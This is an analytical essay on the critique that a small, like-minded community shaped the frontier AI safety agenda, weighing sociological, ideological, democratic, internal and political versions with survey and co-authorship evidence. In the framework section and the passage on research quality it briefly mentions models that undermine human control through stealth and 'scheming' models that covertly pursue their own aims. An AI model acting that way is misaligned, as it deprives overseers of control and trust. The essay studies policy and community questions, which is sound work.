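# The critique that a narrow community set the frontier AI safety agenda

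## What exactly does the critique claim?

Critics of the frontier AI safety agenda claim that a small, like-minded group decided which dangers from advanced AI count as "safety" issues. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They say the group included human extinction, AI that helps people who want to cause mass harm, and AI systems that act beyond their operators' control, but left out the harms that AI already causes in ordinary use. Scholars of AI ethics and the Trump administration both make this charge, despite their very different politics.

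Much of the argument concerns documents of one kind. In a frontier safety framework, a developer names severe risks, sets capability thresholds and states what it will do when a model reaches them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a current example. Google published version 3.1 in April 2026, and it was still the newest edition more than five months later, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. It covers four domains:

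- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The main threshold is a model that gives actors with low to medium resources enough extra ability to add expected harm "at severe scale".
- Cyberattack, with a threshold of much the same form.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google labels this domain exploratory.
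- Machine learning research and misalignment. One threshold is a model that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. A lower one is a model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control.

Rijo counts seven thresholds, five "critical" and two lower "tracked" ones. The frontier-safety part of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a similar structure, with chapters on CBRN, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

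None of the seven thresholds covers false face-recognition matches that lead to wrongful arrests, or hiring software that marks down women. Google states that its other responsibility practices deal with risks outside the framework, so a risk's absence from the list doesn't prove that Google neglects it. But under the framework, a model that reaches a threshold must pass a review of its remaining risk before public release, and biased hiring triggers no such review. The critique is one explanation of that difference.

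Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans, usually through loss of human control. Misuse uplift is the extra ability a model gives someone who wants to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Autonomy risk is the risk of harm from a model that acts by itself beyond what its operators authorised. Developers look for early signs of these dangers with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would make severe harm possible. Everyday harms arise from ordinary AI use and include discrimination, surveillance, fraud, sexual deepfakes, harm to vulnerable users and loss of work. "Everyday" refers to where these harms arise, not to their severity.

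### The groups in the dispute

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with the resources available. It took shape around 2010, partly among philosophers at Oxford, and its early causes included cheap ways to save lives in poor countries. Its members also compare problems by asking how large each one is, how many people already work on it and how much extra effort would help. By that method, a danger that almost nobody works on can rank high even if it is improbable.

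Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its emphasis on extinction comes from multiplying the change in the probability of extinction by the number of future lives at stake. As an invented example, suppose ten trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. An action that cuts the probability of extinction by one in a million would then save ten million lives in expectation, more than almost any charity could. People who reject longtermism may dispute the probability estimate, the moral weight of people who do not yet exist, or the practice of multiplying tiny chances by enormous stakes.

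The rationalist forums are websites, mainly LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Their users write about how to reason well, and many have long written about how an AI more capable than humans could go wrong. Effective altruists, longtermists and rationalists overlap heavily with researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Below, "safety community" refers to these overlapping groups.

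The AI ethics field consists of research and advocacy on fairness, accountability, labour, privacy and power in AI systems already in use. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) dates several of the field's organisations to the same few years when the safety community was founding its own: the Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning group to 2014, the Algorithmic Justice League to 2016 and the AI Now Institute to 2017.

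The two fields use the word "safety" to mean different things. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compared two American policy texts. In the 2022 White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a safe system is one whose risks, including discrimination, stay within acceptable limits under normal operation. In California's bill SB 1047, safety meant preventing incidents with mass casualties or very large financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Disputes over which harms count as safety problems are therefore partly about definitions, and they can continue even where both sides agree on the facts.

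### Epistemic communities and the power to set an agenda

Academic versions of the critique lean on a concept from international relations. The political scientist Peter Haas used it to explain how states that do not understand a technical problem come to a view of their own interests. An epistemic community, in the definition that Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, gave, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common:

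1. values, which give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their domain, from which they work out which policies would have which effects;
3. notions of validity, that is, standards of their own for weighing and accepting knowledge;
4. a policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices that they direct at those problems in the belief that human welfare will gain.

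The mechanism starts when officials are uncertain where their interests lie. Those who had to respond to a possible threat to the ozone layer could not tell from the raw data, so they turned to specialists to interpret the causes and likely consequences. If the specialists then gain positions inside ministries and international secretariats, their way of seeing the problem becomes routine. Haas did not consider this scandalous, and he held that how far governments follow a network of specialists still depends heavily on the distribution of power among and within states.

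The related term "epistemic culture" comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who compared high-energy physics with molecular biology in her 1999 book *Epistemic Cultures*. She found that physicists worked in very large collaborations and spent much of their effort on understanding the errors of their own detectors, while biologists worked at small benches and varied a procedure until it gave a usable result. Haas's concept is about who the experts are and how they influence governments, whereas Knorr Cetina's is about the instruments, habits and formats through which a field comes to accept something as known. Wang draws on research that applies her term to AI safety, where the questions would be what a forum post, a numerical forecast or a model evaluation can establish, and who gets to judge.

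Agenda-setting is influence over which problems people with authority consider at all, which is different from winning a decision. If a council votes only on where to build a road, whoever left buses off the list of options exercised power without casting a vote. In several of the cases Haas introduced, including whaling and nuclear arms control, experts framed the issue early and so brought about the outcomes they preferred "to the exclusion of others". Setting the agenda does not guarantee the desired decision, however. Belfield credits AI researchers with putting lethal autonomous weapons firmly on the international agenda, but notes that they had not obtained a ban.

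Theory has the most influence where events have supplied little evidence. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) found that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the international practice of nuclear arms control. Leaders had no past nuclear war to learn from, so the community's abstract models shaped their expectations of one. There is likewise no past case of human extinction through AI, which makes expert influence over the subject plausible even before anyone looks for evidence of that influence.

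### Four claims that can fail separately

People who state the critique often run several assertions together. Taken apart, they are these:

- Narrowness: the people in the safety community are few and alike, socially and in their beliefs.
- Agenda control: this community set the list of risks that developers and governments treat as AI safety.
- Displacement: everyday harms lost attention, money or legal protection as a result.
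- Discredit: because of where the categories came from, they deserve less belief or have less authority.

Surveys of the community's members would support the narrowness claim if they showed little variety in background, politics and moral outlook. So would records showing that a few donors pay for most of the work, or that the same people train, hire and cite one another. Evidence that people from other countries, disciplines and political traditions reached the same worries on their own would count against it. The result depends on whom the investigator counts as a member. Belfield, who worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, applied Haas's concept of an epistemic community to the "AI community" as a whole, and his list of its new institutions includes both the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment group, and the Algorithmic Justice League. A community that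 broad is not narrow in the critics' sense. Agreement alone is weak evidence of narrowness, because any epistemic community shares values and causal beliefs by definition, and cancer specialists would too. A better test would compare the community with other groups of experts, including those in AI ethics.

Agenda control is a causal claim. Haas described how the contributors to his volume tested such claims by comparing policymakers' beliefs and behaviour before and after experts became active, and by comparing countries where such experts were active with countries where they were not. For AI, dated documents could show that a risk category appeared in the community's writings before it appeared in a company's policy, with known people or texts linking the two. The claim would be weaker if governments or companies had held the same concerns earlier, or had adopted them for their own reasons.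 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose four risk categories closely resemble Google's, contains evidence for and against the claim. OpenAI writes that it designed the document to meet Californian and European legal requirements, but also that its approach draws on a proposal by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's handling of persuasion shows that a community can be narrow without controlling the agenda. In December 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion, a change that Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported in its headline. The updated *Preparedness Framework* tracked three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. One of the objections came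 from within the safety community: *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary that also appeared on LessWrong, called the company's argument for the removal "entirely unpersuasive". Even if the safety community is as uniform as its critics say, OpenAI removed a category that someone in that community wanted to keep.

One commentator does not speak for a whole community, and some of the staff who made the decision may have belonged to it, so the episode does not refute the agenda claim in general. It does mean that measuring how alike these people are cannot settle who wrote the list. The list can also change. OpenAI's governance framework includes harmful manipulation, which is closely related to persuasion, among its categories. In August 2026 the company said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging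 Face breach*).

The displacement claim depends mainly on the causal link in the words "as a result." Critics would need to show that budgets, staff or legal protections for everyday harms shrank, or grew more slowly than they otherwise would have, because extinction and misuse took their place. The claim fails if both kinds of work grew together, or if companies neglected discrimination for commercial reasons unrelated to the safety community, even though the harms are real. A harm's absence from a framework doesn't settle whether it was displaced, since a developer may deal with it under another policy. It would help to compare how binding the policies are, by checking whether the other policy can also delay a release and whether outsiders can verify that the company follows it.

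Developers give reasons for what they leave out. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a capability when the risk is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Biased hiring is arguably not net new, because employers discriminated long before they had software, and not instantaneous, because the harm builds up over many separate decisions. OpenAI's governance framework has a similar effect, because its definition of systemic risk includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A screening tool that wrongly cost 200,000 applicants $10,000 each would do $2 billion of damage, but it is hard to say what the single incident would be. A defender can argue that such criteria divide the work sensibly, since employment law and ordinary product testing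 already exist for slow, familiar harms. A critic can reply that whoever wrote the criteria decided in advance which harms would count, and that a wrongful arrest should count as irremediable for the person jailed.

The discredit claim contains two charges that need different evidence. One concerns credibility, meaning whether the risks are as likely and as grave as the community believes. If people with similar assumptions checked one another's work and outsiders did not, that can be a reason to doubt their conclusions, though it does not make them false. Failed predictions would strengthen that doubt, while confirmation by experts with no ties to the community, or incidents of the kinds the community warned about, would weaken it.

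The other charge concerns legitimacy, meaning who had the right to choose on everyone's behalf. A list of risks could be accurate and still lack legitimacy if the people who bear the everyday harms had no say in it. The relevant evidence is who took part, who could object, and whether any elected body approved the result. If a legislature debated the categories in public and wrote them into law, they would gain legitimacy, but the underlying forecasts would be no more accurate.

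## Who makes the critique, and where do its versions part?

Few critics make all four claims. Social scientists, AI ethicists, political philosophers, researchers inside the field and the Trump administration make different versions of the critique. They disagree about who belongs to the narrow group, what counts as evidence against it and what governments should do.

### The sociological critique

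Shazeda Ahmed, a postdoctoral researcher at UCLA, and her co-authors tried to describe how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself. Their 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, argues that the circles around effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk (risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) have merged into a single epistemic community. An abstract for a talk by Ahmed, published by Princeton's centre for information technology policy, lists the four sites they analysed: web forums and career advice (counted together), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Newcomers find friends and a direction through forums and careers advisers. Forecasters put a date or a probability on a worry, researchers frame it as a technical problem in their papers, and prizes attract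 people to work on it.

In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed about the project's origin. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and later convicted of fraud, was putting large sums into the community's causes. Ahmed wanted to know what the money would do for a tight-knit group that already had members in influential places. She found that some computer science professors used grants from his fund to buy a semester free of teaching, without asking what project was behind the money. People wearing effective altruist merchandise told her that they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. These observations suggest that the community reaches well beyond its committed members, and that the people it reaches do not all think alike.

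The paper explains how the community holds together better than it shows what the community controls. It defines an epistemic community by shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, a looser definition than Haas's. The abstract bases its case for influence on members working throughout industry, universities and policy organisations, which shows that they are present but not that they changed anyone's mind. The paper also sets aside parallel communities, including AI ethics, so a reader cannot tell which of the four practices are specific to AI safety.

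*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer article that criticises the field on related grounds, also contains the obvious reply to the critique, that silos and gatekeeping are common side effects of expertise in any field. The special issue that carried Ahmed's paper is an example. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, asked around for unpublished papers on power in AI and had the contributors review one another's work, because earlier reviewers had discouraged them from naming power as a problem. Safety researchers could give a similar reason for relying on their own forums, since until recently most academics dismissed their subject as fringe.

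Ahmed asks mainly for scrutiny. She told Hendrix that the community now faced more criticism but still no accountability, and that she wanted a record of the alternatives before people forgot they had existed.

### The ideological critique

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres begin by asking why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. They attribute the pursuit of AGI to a "bundle" of seven overlapping ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR. Torres is a philosopher who worked on AI safety and spent ten years in the TESCREAL movement, which both now criticize. As Torres describes it, the movement hopes that machine superintelligence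 will let people re-engineer humanity and spread through space, but fears that by default it will destroy everyone.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the institute's summary of the paper, traces the moral framework behind AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. According to the summary, those discriminatory attitudes persist in the movement, and its members use the language of safety to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work instead on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Burrell gave the example of a system that only diagnoses disease.

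Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains at most half of what the leading AI companies do, and believes almost nobody would be talking about AGI today without these ideologies. Much of the evidence is biographical. Two of DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, were involved in the movement before they started the company, and Torres says much the same of OpenAI and Anthropic.

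However, shared origins don't show shared beliefs. Globaia, whose guide presents the paper to general readers, acknowledges that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. The critique may still explain what started the race to build AGI, but it can't establish what today's safety researchers think. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history Torres co-wrote with Beard, also complicates the critique. It divides the study of existential risk into three waves and attributes an explicitly transhumanist worldview to the first.

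The bundle may also be too broad to explain the list of risks. Torres has argued that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", who want AI built as fast as possible, have more or less identical visions of the future. If the same ideas shaped both the people who write safety thresholds and the people who oppose them, those ideas cannot explain why the thresholds cover biological weapons but not biased hiring, though they might explain why both sides talk so much about superintelligence.

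Torres's tone has since hardened. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) called the movement "a dangerous cult" and the company "basically an EA organization", and warned that the sale would send billions of dollars to effective altruism. Much of the evidence concerns personal conduct, such as the career advice Bankman-Fried received from William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, and the $18.5 million that an umbrella organisation paid for a "castle" in Oxfordshire. This gives reasons to distrust the movement's leaders with money, but has little bearing on whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen.

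### The democratic critique

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, direct their criticism at the research agenda. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), a one-page article in Science, they observed that major companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety even as they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a new taskforce. Lazar and Nelson considered the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and held that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the present or future dangers of advanced AI.

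Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that a sociotechnical approach treats an AI model as one part of a larger system that includes the people, institutions and rules around it. For example, a hypothetical hospital triage model could pass every laboratory test and still do harm because overworked nurses never overrule it. The same outlook had led Lazar to question the focus on extinction a few weeks earlier, when a group of AI technologists signed a statement calling its prevention a global priority. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that history suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. If they are right, the make-up of the group that sets the AI safety agenda is itself a safety problem.

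Governments soon had to choose between the narrower and the wider meaning of safety. The Edinburgh Futures Institute noted that the British government had centred its November 2023 summit on grave risks from frontier AI. On the summit's first day, US Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. But Chen (2023), who directs policy at the research institute Data & Society, objected in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that the speech still tied policymaking to "safe AI".

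In the most practical reply, Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* warned that once the term covers decisions such as which ethnicities an image generator should include, conservatives may come to see the whole subject as "woke AI". Semafor also reported that people working on algorithmic bias and surveillance had, until recently, considered their fields entirely separate from AI safety. If so, nobody excluded them from AI safety. But a government that funds "safety" could still support one field at the expense of the other, which is closer to Lazar and Nelson's worry. Their evidence is that companies invested in one kind of team while cutting another. This is suggestive, but a company shedding staff everywhere might have made the same cuts.

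How safety researchers define their own field is also unclear. On a simple account, AI safety research is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include work on biased hiring. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find this account appealing but argue that it conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field think and talk.

Some safety researchers have since taken up the sociotechnical programme. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports on a November 2023 meeting, co-organised by Lazar, that brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) has a co-author from the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for a pause in AI development. It cites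 Lazar and Nelson and reports "significant overlap" in the outcomes that the different camps want.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio answered the suggestion that only a small group has had a say by pointing to the international scientific report he was chairing. The report involved a panel drawn from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, and more than 70 experts. It brought more people into weighing the evidence, but it is weaker proof that they chose the subject, because governments asked them to report on the safety of advanced AI.

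### Criticism from inside the field

Carla Zoe Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when they published *Democratising Risk* (2021), a critique of existential-risk research. They considered academic study of human extinction commendable and overdue, but objected to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they thought had dominated the field since its founding. This approach combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, including that of people who would not otherwise exist.

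Much of the argument depends on how existential catastrophe is defined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition includes any future in which humanity never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. By that standard, a society that lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technical progress belongs in the same category as one that died in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would accept this. In their view, a field that speaks for all of humanity should not depend on a moral outlook that few people hold.

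Cremer and Kemp gave figures for the approach's dominance and for its unpopularity. Two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations by May 2021, against 24 for a 2018 paper that offered another way of thinking about such risks. In a survey of philosophers, only 23.6% identified with consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs. Both figures are weak evidence. Bostrom's papers had many more years to collect citations, and philosophers are a poor proxy for the public. Cremer and Kemp admitted that nobody knew what the public thought of transhumanism. They also conceded that a view's unpopularity doesn't make it wrong, so their evidence bears more on legitimacy than on credibility.

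They proposed separating the study of extinction from the ethics of ideal futures, borrowing methods from established risk assessment, bringing in a wider range of researchers and letting deliberative democratic bodies shape policy. In the harsher book version, *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) added that the approach suits the interests of elites who contribute to existential risk.

The paper's reception itself became evidence for the critique. Cremer (2021), in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, wrote that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. Some senior scholars tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer did not know whether the fear was warranted. In the comments, one person replied that whoever had given the warning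 "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of EA Funds, another funder, expressed interest in paying for critiques. Such assurances help, but researchers who believe that criticism would lose them grants may keep quiet whatever the funders intend.

A better objection to the argument itself came from a commenter who said Cremer and Kemp never discussed how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. Today's voters could unanimously accept a risk that falls mainly on people not yet born. The critique also applies only partly to AI policy, because Google's thresholds do not depend on technological maturity, and someone who has never heard of transhumanism can object to a model that helps build a chemical weapon.

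Transformer, a publication that covers AI, makes a more practical complaint about how safety researchers work. They share funders, move between the same non-profits and companies, and often live together. Many publish on LessWrong or on its selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, which does not admit people just because they work on alignment professionally. Transformer published this criticism even though, as the article discloses, its primary funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), perhaps the best-known backer of the network the article describes.

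The article's examples concern research quality. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Another group of researchers compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when researchers were too ready to see what they hoped for. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the scheming papers.

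Transformer offers some excuses for this insularity. The field worked almost alone for close to a decade, universities cannot afford to train frontier models, and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. The article recommends that researchers submit their ideas to outsiders and earn the outsiders' trust. Hendrycks's remark also shows that people inside the network disagree in public about what it should study.

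### The political campaign

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported his claim that effective altruist billionaires had funded a $1 billion plot. Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors, chiefly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks also cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

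Weiss-Blatt's funding map is evidence that the funding is concentrated. The polling does not show that the money changed anyone's mind, because a comparison of two countries cannot show what Americans would have thought without the donors. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". If he is right, spending a billion dollars gave the donors very little control over the public's agenda. He added that a risk should not be dismissed because some wealthy people believe in it.

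The campaign widened in September 2026, after Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and others called for slower AI development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, saying "The whole thing is a hoax."

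A memo then began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, attributed it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (2026) to an unnamed Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) later called it "a White House memo", which is misleading about who wrote it. The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that the movement puts "shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over living ones. It names Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network.

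Scholars had raised the last of those accusations earlier. Cremer and Kemp, who did not want to speed up AI, had warned that strong longtermism may rank hypothetical future lives above current ones. Six days before the Axios story appeared, Torres also placed Amodei among the first effective altruists.

Anthropic rejects the effective altruist label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and her brother has said in interviews that he is not a member. But Scribner cites reporting by Time that found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders, and Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee and a leading advocate of the movement. These ties support the claim that the community was narrow. To show that this community controlled the agenda, the memo's author would have to explain why Altman, Hassabis and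 Elon Musk also called for a slowdown after AI agents had hacked outside companies.

According to Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, the administration attacked effective altruism to discredit worries about AI before they became legislation, because it feared that slower development would mean losing ground to China and a fall in the stock market. Some of the hostility is commercial and crosses party lines. A Democratic donor with a stake in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's claims about AI safety were "bullshit". Motives alone don't show that the critics' accusations are false or that AI safety donors' fears are unfounded. The campaign does not seem to have calmed the public, since a Politico poll that Nolan and Forlini cite found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying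 humanity.

By November 2026 effective altruist organisations were responding to the critique themselves. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but that global health and development has received much more money for many years. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to pledge part of their income, thought it was good that the movement has no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". At the movement's New York conference in October, the geneticist Nadav Brandes praised its AI safety work and in effect agreed with the critics about its influence, saying that without those pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously today.

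### Where the versions part

All five versions of the critique concern a narrow group, but not the same one. Sacks and his allies do not claim that attention to extinction crowded out work on discrimination or surveillance, so evidence about everyday harms does not support their version. Evidence about concentrated funding supports several versions. The versions differ most in their remedies. The democratic critics want AI safety to cover more kinds of harm, whereas the administration wants less regulation of AI.

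| Version | The narrow group | Claims it relies on most | What its holders want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociological | Overlapping effective altruist and AI safety circles | Narrowness, agenda control | Scrutiny and accountability |
| Ideological | Adherents of the TESCREAL ideologies, including company founders | Agenda control, discredit | Work on defined tasks instead of AGI |
| Democratic | Those who set the technical research agenda | Displacement, legitimacy | More kinds of harm and expertise within AI safety |
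| Internal | Techno-utopian scholars, their funders and a close-knit research network | Narrowness, discredit | Outside review, varied funding, public deliberation |
| Political | Effective altruist donors and Anthropic's leaders | Narrowness, agenda control, discredit | Less regulation and no slowdown |

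## How alike are the people in the safety community?

The narrowness claim holds that the people in the safety community are few and alike. Their number is easier to check than their similarity. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count of staff at organisations that work on AI safety, put the field at about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, three quarters of them in technical research, and at about 1,100 in 2025, which is growth of roughly 40% a year. One commenter thought the count much too low because it omitted dozens of organisations. Even at three times the size, the field would be small beside AI research as a whole. For comparison, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) drew a random survey sample of 10,550 AI researchers from those who had published at six leading venues in a single year.

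A group made up largely of computer scientists will be mostly male whatever its members believe, so the safety community should be compared with the profession it recruits from to see whether it is more uniform.

### Demographic traits

Press descriptions of the community, including Fortune's, often use figures from the effective altruism movement's 2024 survey. Of the 2,078 respondents, 68.8% were men, 75% were white, 70% leaned left and 46% were vegan or vegetarian. Their average age was 32.4, up from 27.4 in 2014. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the top 25.

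These figures describe a movement rather than a research field. Only 28.7% of respondents gave full-time work on an important cause as their main way of doing good. Those people, about 600 at most, are spread across global health, animal welfare and other causes as well as AI. The analysts also could not check how representative the answers were, because people chose whether to respond and nobody knows the movement's true membership. They suspected that less committed members were under-represented.

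For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. They work at AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research. Men outnumbered women by about two to one among the effective altruists but by almost nine to one among the alignment researchers. About 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive, against about 55% of the alignment researchers. Using the effective altruism movement's survey to describe safety researchers will therefore make them look more female and more left-wing than they are.

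Berg and his co-authors recruited nearly everyone through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so their sample favours people who read those sites. A commenter suspected that the respondents were mostly junior. The team replied that about 80% of the alignment researchers had funding and that 18% led, or helped to lead, an organisation.

Comparable figures for AI researchers in general are patchy. Dreksler and her co-authors surveyed AI researchers in May 2024, and 582 responded, a response rate of 6.2%. Of the 459 who answered a question about politics, 69.5% placed themselves between 0 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 that apparently runs from left to right, and 16.1% between 6 and 10. A separate project interviewed 97 AI researchers about risks from AI, of whom 87 were men.

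| | Effective altruists | Alignment researchers | AI researchers in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 69% | about 90% | 90% |
| Left of centre | 70% | about 55% | 70% |
| Right of centre | 4.5% | about 3% | 16% |
| Left-leaning people for each right-leaning one | 16 | 17 | 4 |

On these numbers, alignment researchers are about as male as their profession and, if anything, less left-wing. They differ in having fewer conservatives. Only four of the roughly 125 alignment researchers identified as conservative. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be as high as 8%, which is still half the figure for AI researchers in general. The gap is less certain for effective altruists, because their survey counted libertarians (7.3%) separately, which a left-to-right scale does not do. If every libertarian counted as right-leaning, the movement's ratio of left to right would fall from 16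 to about 6.

The AE Studio survey probably overstates how male the whole community is, because it covered technical researchers and did not aim to include policy staff, who make up a good part of the field. Among 719 applicants to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, women were more likely than men to be interested in AI governance, while men leaned most towards studying models' internal workings.

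The figure of 75% white for the movement is harder to interpret. The movement's main hubs include London and the San Francisco Bay Area, whereas many AI researchers are in China, so a fair comparison would need figures for each country.

Geography is the only trait for which some of the evidence also covers the AI ethics field. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics, 85 of whom worked in North America or Europe. Technical research was the main area for 32 of them. At least 53 of the other 61 (87%) must have worked in North America or Europe, since only eight respondents worked elsewhere. The survey can't give a figure for AI ethics alone, because the 61 include policy researchers and philosophers who may belong to the safety community, and because most respondents came through a single conference. It does suggest that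 the safety community's critics are also concentrated in North America and Europe.

The safety community is demographically narrow, but it seems to have inherited much of that narrowness from AI research. The clearest exception is its shortage of conservatives. Degrees from elite universities and meatless diets are documented for effective altruists, but they may not be equally common among people who work on AI safety.

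### Who works with whom

Demographic similarity and professional ties need not go together. The largest attempt to measure professional ties is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a study of co-authorship released in December 2025 by Roytburg and Miller, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon and Emory.

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those whose main topic was neither field, which left 6,442. Each paper's score was the share of its matched keywords that came from the safety list, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75. The 2,874 papers that scored 1 were classed as "pure" safety papers, the 2,959 that scored 0 as pure ethics papers,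 and the other 609 as mixed. They scored authors in the same way across all their papers, and limited the author network to the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. The study measured it as the share of co-author links that join two people from the same field, and found 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics.

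The overall figure is higher than both field scores because a link between a safety author and an ethics author lowers both fields' scores but counts only once in the total. For every 100 such links, the two field scores imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of the 591 links, or 83.1%, are within a field.

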